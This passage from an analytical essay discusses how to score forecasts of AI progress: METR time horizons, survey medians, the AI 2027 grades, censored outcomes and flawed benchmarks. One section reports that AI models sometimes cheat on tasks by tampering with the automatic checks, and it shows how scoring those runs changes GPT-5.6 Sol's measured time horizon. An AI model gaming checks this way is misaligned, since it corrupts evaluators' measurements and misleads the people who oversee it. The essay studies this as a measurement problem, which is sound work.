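| 40 hours | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 100 hours | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 2.63 | 1.17 |
| 200 hours | 0.75 | 1.53 | 1.86 | 4.13 | 2.67 |

Even a forecast with a perfect median has a loss of 0.28 because of the distance between its outer percentiles. Cotra's forecast scores better than the rival if the outcome is below about 36 hours. If she had also given a full distribution, normal on the logarithmic scale, its CRPS would be about 0.2 doublings for an outcome of 24 hours and 1.6 for 100 hours. A point forecast of 24 hours would score 2.1 in the second case, so her range would improve her score even though the outcome lay far outside it.

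The rival forecast's median has some basis in Cotra's own calculations. In the footnotes to her March reassessment, she worked out what three trend lines would have implied in January, starting from five hours. METR's long-run doubling time of 212 days gave 16.4 hours, its 118-day estimate since 2024 gave 43, and the pace of 2025 alone gave 54. She also noted that the lines should have started at Claude Opus 4.5's release in November rather than at the new year. Adding those five weeks gives about 19, 54 and 69 hours. Her median was near the low end of this range, and two of the three results exceeded her 80th percentile.

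Cotra wrote the reassessment on 5 March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She guessed that the time horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She relied less on the uncertain 12-hour figure than on the tasks behind it. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four on every attempt. But most of those task lengths were researchers' estimates.

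The reassessment is a new forecast and doesn't replace the old one in a scoring record. It is harder to score because "over 100 hours" comes without percentiles. It also doesn't show that the January forecast failed. The year isn't over, so the losses in the table are still hypothetical. Faisal's article gives a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours and no later AI model beats it, the loss would be about 0.65.

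METR has also changed the measure twice since January. It released a new task suite 15 days after the forecast, which raised Opus 4.5's time horizon by 11%. Multiplying Cotra's three percentiles by 1.11 to adjust for this would move them by only 0.15 doublings. METR changed the tasks again in November. This change matters more, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the earlier suite unreliable, and most of Cotra's range is above 16 hours.

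Cotra also made ten yes-or-no forecasts in January, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. Her *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of 13 August. AI models had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as she had expected. None had planned a wedding, which she had thought an AI was unlikely to do. The hardest forecast to score gave a 20% chance that an AI system would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough for publication. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64 if AI is judged to have met that standard and 0.04 if not. This choice changes the average score over all ten forecasts by 0.06. By comparison, a forecaster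 whose 80% and 20% probabilities are accurate expects an average of 0.16.

She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But a review in August is biased toward finding forecasts too slow, because an early event counts against a forecast as soon as it happens, while a missing event can't count as a failure until the deadline. A record such as the longest time horizon can likewise exceed a December forecast in March, but can't be judged to have fallen short until December.

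### What 421 people predicted for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The AI Digest recruited mostly through social media and its own newsletter, and the respondents represent people who follow AI closely and have high expectations for it. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

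| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
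| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so people who answered at different times had different starting points. This makes the nearly perfect FrontierMath median less impressive. The median was about 30% below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the two groups' errors partly cancelled. OpenAI also measured the 24% score for o3 itself, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%.

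On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents relied on their sense that the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they could draw attention to dangerous abilities. On RE-Bench, a few forecasts exceeded Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score, probably because the respondents had not considered that there was a limit.

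OSWorld's outcome is less certain than it appears in the table. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from 6 points to nearly 13. The 86% coverage may still be based on the first figure.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. The median on a fourth question, about persuasion, was 40%, but it can't be scored because OpenAI deleted that category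 in April 2025. All four questions depended on ratings that OpenAI gave its own products, under rules it could change.

### Why the revenue forecast was so low

Among the quantities that grew, revenue had the least accurate forecasts. The median forecast was about half the outcome, and only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. Epoch AI found little sign that respondents had confused annualised revenue with the lower total for the year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly to the full-year total, and the rest were vague. The survey had also supplied an annualised starting figure, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth factor got an annualised answer.

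The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The table separates the effect of the baseline from the effect of the growth rate. The trend line extends the combined growth rate that Todd's article gives for 2024, which is 3.2-fold a year.

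| Growth assumed for 2025 | From $4.7 billion | From $6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line, 3.2-fold | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Survey median, 3.4-fold | $16 billion | $22 billion |
| Actual growth, 4.75-fold | $22 billion | $30.4 billion |

On a logarithmic scale, the old baseline explains about half of the miss and faster growth explains the other half. The respondents did no worse than a trend line, which would have given a slightly lower forecast from the same figure.

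Extending each company's trend separately would have done better. Todd reports three- to fourfold growth for OpenAI and tenfold growth for Anthropic. At those rates, their combined revenue would have reached $26 billion to $31 billion. But the rates partly reflect growth during 2025, so a forecaster at the end of 2024 would have been less sure of them.

### Earlier forecasts and expert panels

Older tournaments produced much larger errors. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. It reached 50% by June 2022, almost the score they had forecast for three years later. Progress was also faster than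 forecast on MMLU, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) about both distant catastrophes and the next few years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84 respectively, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts did slightly better, but a single question can't show which group forecasts AI better.

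The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel every few months. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which included questions about near-term progress in METR's time horizons and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The resolution rule is clear, but nobody will be able to score those dates for decades. The time horizon forecasts should be ready to score much sooner.

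Asking a panel the same question repeatedly allows another check before the outcome is known. A forecast should already reflect everything the forecaster expects to learn, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If a panel keeps moving its dates earlier, its previous forecasts probably gave too little weight to evidence it already had. The Forecasting Research Institute has made this check possible by repeating a question from its first round in the summer of 2025.

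### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a narrative scenario with numerical predictions, so the AI Futures Project grades its pace rather than its probabilities. A pace of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. The project put the overall pace for 2025 at about 0.65.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The leading company in the scenario reached a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach it until October. AI's contribution to software research was also behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its starting level.

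The score for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which prediction it is compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's forecasting program that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error. The first figure may be a fairer test of the reasoning behind the scenario, but a public record should use the second because readers saw that curve in April 2025.

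The method of averaging matters about as much. The 0.65 comes from averaging categories of predictions. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors have a sensible reason for preferring categories, since they consider ability a better guide than computing power to when advanced AI will arrive, but they did not announce the choice beforehand.

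In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to between 0.7 and 0.9. The authors had removed older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the increase overstates how far reality had caught up with the scenario. One of the removed predictions, 85% on SWE-bench Verified, was a clear miss. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for judging where AI stands now, but they have to stay in a forecaster's record. Among the remaining quantitative predictions, the largest error was in the one about public concern over AI, which barely rose in the survey the authors had chosen. They also count the section on mid-2026 as more of a miss, since China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

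Outsiders disagree even about whether the scenario overestimates or underestimates AI progress. In the scenario, AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which Zvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Both could be right, because an AI system can speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks. In addition, METR's figure measures Anthropic's overall progress, not only AI's contribution to software research.

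These grades don't measure how accurate the authors' own beliefs were. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, one of them pointed out that the scenario was faster than the team's median forecast. The team has since moved its dates later, during 2025, and then slightly earlier, by August 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project published an update whose title put the intelligence explosion in "2027 After All".

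### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasters in the 2021 and 2022 contests mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By 2025, forecasts were missing in both directions. The survey's medians were clearly too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but its revenue forecast was slightly too low. Shifting every forecast upwards to correct for the earlier underestimates would have made the SWE-bench error worse. Even revenue forecasts can quickly go from too low to too high. Extending Anthropic's growth from the spring of 2026 would have given about five times its actual run rate in October.

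There is little evidence that people forecast better than trend lines. The survey's forecasts were far better than assuming no change, but that is a weak test when scores are rising fast. On the two benchmarks that allow a closer comparison, Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curves predicted 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, compared with the survey's 88% and 62%. The survey was much more accurate than the curve on RE-Bench, although that curve described an agent with less computing time. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.39).

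These comparisons rest on very few independent outcomes. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave 906 valid intervals, and about 77% of them contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. But those intervals were forecasts of only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, dozens of the intervals that missed would have contained the outcome.

The seven outcomes aren't independent either. When OpenAI announced o3, the records on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath jumped by 17 and 22 points on the same day. If *n* forecast errors vary by the same amount and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as that of

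*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks count as 1.7 independent ones, and 50 benchmarks count as just under two. The true correlation is unknown. It can't have been close to 1 in 2025, when the median was too high on one programming test and too low on a hacking test, but adding more benchmarks from the same year still helps much less than adding another year. The AI Digest has run its survey again for 2026, and comparing those forecasts with trend lines fitted to the same starting data will give a second year's evidence.

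## When the outcome cannot be measured or means something else

Every scoring rule requires a measurable outcome. Measuring the outcome became difficult for forecasts of METR's time horizon in May 2026, when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour limit of METR's task suite.

The suite had too few tasks that the best AI models fail. METR estimates an AI model's time horizon by finding where it goes from passing shorter tasks to failing longer ones. If a model usually passes the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than those tasks, but nobody can tell how much longer. As Lee explains, Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks, so METR could barely put an upper limit on the model's ability. In its February progress report, METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

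Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this ceiling applies only to 50% success, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80%. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 4 hours, well inside the suite's range. A forecaster could use the 80% series once the 50% series reaches its limit, but only for forecasts of 80% success. In METR's formula, an 80% time horizon of 4 hours implies a 50% time horizon of 16 hours if the slope *β* is 1, and 40 hours if *β* is 0.6.

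### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The next difficulty was that AI models sometimes cheat, passing a task's automatic check without doing the task, for example by tampering with the check. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the result. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June, the 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

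The table shows how each figure would answer four questions about whether GPT-5.6 Sol had passed a given time horizon.

| Threshold | 11.3 hours | About 71 hours | Over 270 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 24 hours (Cotra's January median for the end of 2026) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100 hours (Cotra's March guess) | No | No | Yes |
| 167 hours (one working month) | No | No | Yes |

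Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a time horizon of one month was late 2029. By the highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, that forecast was more than three years too late, but by the lowest, the model didn't set a record. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress if time horizons double every 131 days.

A few disputed runs can change the time horizon this much because the success curve is flat. Suppose an AI model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, passes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the scorer leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6, these rates correspond to time horizons of 3.9, 16 and 66 hours.

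For most forecasts, counting cheating as failure is the safest choice, since it gives credit only for work the AI model has shown it can do. But none of the three treatments is clearly right, and this one can underestimate an AI model that could have done the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how easily an AI model can fool the checks, which few forecasters want to predict. Leaving the runs out probably overestimates ability, because cheating raises an AI model's score more on tasks it can't do, so those tasks are more likely to be left out.

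### Scoring a forecast with only a lower bound

Statisticians call an outcome censored if they know only that it lies above or below some limit. The outcome for Mythos Preview is censored at 16 hours.
Scoring it as exactly 16 hours would give the best score to a forecast of 16 hours and penalise a forecast of 40, which may have been right.

It is better to score only what the bound settles. The simplest way is to take the probability that a forecast gave to "at least 16 hours" and calculate its Brier score. A fuller version uses the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. If the outcome is at least *L*, then it exceeds every threshold *x* below *L*, and the part of the CRPS that the scorer can calculate is

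∫ *F*(*x*)² d*x*, for all *x* below *L*.

As before, *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*. Both scores remain proper if *L* is the known limit of the test, not a number someone picked after seeing the result.

A record can't fall, so a lower bound from May also holds for the record at the end of the year. The table applies the 16-hour bound to Cotra's January forecast, the invented rival forecast from the previous section, and a new invented forecast of slow progress. Each forecast is assumed to be a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale.

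| Forecast (20th percentile, median, 80th percentile) | Chance of at least 16 hours | Brier score | CRPS below 16 hours, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: 4.5, 8 and 14 hours | 15% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Cotra: 15, 24 and 40 hours | 76% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rival: 20, 43 and 92 hours | 86% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The bound is strong evidence against the slow forecast but barely distinguishes between the other two. The rival's slightly better scores aren't evidence that its higher median was more accurate, because a forecast of a million hours would have received a perfect score. A full measurement could still favour Cotra's forecast.

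Dropping censored outcomes would bias the record, because the results censored by a ceiling are the highest ones. Suppose a forecaster predicts 12 hours for each of three AI models, and the measurements are 10 hours, 14 hours and "at least 16". If the last result is dropped, the forecasts look unbiased, because one was 2 hours too high and the other 2 hours too low. The third forecast was at least 4 hours too low, so the three were too low on average.

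METR's human times contain censored data too. If someone works on a task for six hours and gives up, the task probably takes such a person more than six hours. METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length, according to the January note by one of its researchers. The researcher accepts that counting failures as lower bounds would raise the estimated task lengths. ErnestScribbler estimated that including failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28 to 47%. This would shift the whole series but hardly change the doubling time, so it matters much less for a forecast of growth than for a forecast that a time horizon will pass a fixed number of hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time as well.

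### METR's update of November 2026

A harder test can turn a lower bound into a measurement. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results under a title that describes AI abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months on the new suite's longer and more open-ended tasks, while Newsroom America gives four months for the earlier chart. Kinniment and colleagues also calculate a new capability index, MCI, so METR no longer relies on time horizons alone.

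The link between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is matters more for longer tasks. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that test this link, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues have an appendix on such diagnostics and another on how they estimated difficulty.

The update helps most with forecasts that differ widely. GPT-6 Astra came out 283 days after Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours with the three doubling times that METR published in January gives these predictions for the time horizon at GPT-6 Astra's release date.

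| Doubling time | Predicted time horizon | If the outcome is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 14.5 hours | Too low by a factor of 2.8 |
| 131 days | 24 hours | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
| 89 days | 48 hours | Too high by a factor of 1.2 |

The 40-hour figure is a literal reading of the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, so this outcome is evidence against the 196-day rate but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The new suite may also have shifted the scale, as METR's smaller revision in January did.

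Whether the update settles a forecast also depends on the forecast's wording. Forecasts of "METR's latest estimate" now have an outcome, but forecasts of a value on Time Horizon 1.1 still have only "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview and the disputed figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasts for later years, such as Ho and colleagues' 17 weeks for October 2028, will need further measurements and possibly another task suite.

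The AI models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which its researchers graded, and to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Whether a forecast came true could therefore depend on its wording. "An AI model will design a test that METR finds useful" would fail, while "an AI model will reach METR's bar for designing tests" might succeed. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects it to remain hard to establish trends on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

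### When the test is faulty

In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because it considered the benchmark flawed. Anyone can still run the problems and get a score, but the score no longer means what forecasters assumed when they made their predictions.

Suppose that in January 2026 one forecaster gave a 10% chance that the best score would pass 95% by the end of the year, and another, who expected rapid progress, gave 70%. If flawed problems keep every score below 95%, the answer is no, however good AI models become. The first forecaster then gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the second gets 0.49, although the second may have been right about AI and wrong only about the test.

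Companies have little reason to report results on a benchmark they no longer trust, so the best published score can stay the same while AI models improve. A rule that uses that score would then show a slowdown that never happened.

The forecaster can keep the old test, switch to a replacement or cancel the question. Keeping the old test preserves the original question, but its meaning may have changed. Switching requires an estimate of how scores on the two tests relate. Cancelling is reasonable if the forecaster wrote down the condition for it beforehand. Otherwise it is too tempting to cancel only the forecasts that are going badly. Forecasts that came due before OpenAI abandoned the test, such as Pimpale and colleagues', stay in the record with their original scores.

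### Benchmark trends and work inside AI companies

Naam's criticism would apply even to a perfectly measured time horizon. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI models complete real internal tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates from these figures an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because it allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Google's chart covers a single period, so only OpenAI's data can show a trend.

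OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which allows a partial check. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's S-shaped formula to those rates, treating every task as if its length were the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
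| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value at 80% success agrees with Naam's. The 80% time horizon also barely grew in seven months, which fits Naam's claim that progress inside OpenAI was much slower than the trend lines implied. But the values in this row are extrapolated far below the task lengths in the data, and rounding alone could put the time horizon between 9 and 17 minutes in March and between 12 and 21 minutes in October.

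The 50% time horizon is more reliable here, and it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.9-fold. The gap between benchmark and workplace therefore widened by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success, but OpenAI's data don't show the almost complete lack of growth that the 80% figures suggest.

Impossible tasks and broken tools lower the 80% figure most. If 15% of the tasks in a workplace are impossible as stated, an AI model that solves every other task succeeds 85% of the time, and only a few real failures would bring it below 80%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but the size of the adjustment is an estimate.

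The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished AI models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers delegate more monitoring and less programming next year, the average will rise even if AI doesn't improve. If they respond to better AI by giving it harder tasks, the average will understate the improvement. METR's suite avoids both problems because its tasks stay the same.

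### What defenders of the benchmarks reply

METR has never presented its time horizons as a measure of ordinary work. Its task lengths are the times newcomers take, and in a METR trial, staff who already knew the code were 5 to 18 times as fast. Naam accepts that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold but considers 33-fold too large for familiarity to explain. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 10 accounts for about two thirds of a 33-fold gap. At 50% success, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours and the 2.2 hours at OpenAI is about 18-fold, which is at the top of the range in METR's trial. Familiarity with the project could therefore explain most of the difference in level, provided OpenAI estimated how long its own experienced staff would take.

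Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score every task, none involves other AI agents, and few require careful use of limited resources or carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The list supports a weaker conclusion, that the tasks are easier than most jobs. METR agrees with that, and found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

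Defenders put more weight on the rate of growth than on the level. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the time horizons were very different. In the January note, METR's researcher argues that the slope of the long-run trend was always more important than any one AI model's time horizon. The researcher also mentions an exception. OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, didn't predict whether an AI model could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. The researcher also warns that companies can train AI models on any kind of task that a program can grade, which makes it hard to build a benchmark of such tasks without overstating real ability.

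OpenAI's figures suggest that time horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, though the growth rates are of the same order at 50% success. The figures cover one company over seven months and rely on OpenAI's own estimates of task length. Naam has a good case against reading METR's chart as a forecast of what AI can do unsupervised in a workplace, but the evidence that the trend itself is an illusion is much weaker. Even an accurate workplace time horizon wouldn't measure how much AI speeds up research, since people also spend time writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes.

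### Rules to write down beforehand

A forecaster might predict that the longest 50% time horizon will exceed 200 hours by the end of 2027. They can prevent most of the disputes described above by settling four matters when they publish the forecast.

- **Version.** Name the task suite and the date on which to read the result. For example: "METR's November 2026 suite, as published on 31 March 2028, for AI models released by 31 December 2027." The three months allow for delays in testing. If METR revises the suite, the forecast should use the old one for as long as METR reports results on it.
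- **Fallback measure.** State what happens if METR publishes only a lower bound. A bound above 200 hours resolves the forecast as "yes", while a lower one leaves it open and triggers the fallback. The ECI is a reasonable choice, with a threshold fixed in advance. METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement for the same money, has no pass mark for AI models to saturate. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes results from only one project, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and the estimates ran from $0 to $3,300. That is too narrow to replace a suite of hundreds of tasks.
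- **Cheating.** Say whether a run with cheating counts as a failure, and who decides that cheating took place. If METR publishes several values, the forecast should name the treatment it uses, and a second score under another treatment shows how much the choice matters.
- **Real use.** Add a separate forecast of a workplace measure, such as OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, and score it separately. Averaging it with the benchmark forecast would hide the very gap it is there to reveal. The measure should be one that a company has already published more than once by the same method. METR's assessment of Anthropic would be a poor choice, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, and nobody outside could check a disputed result.
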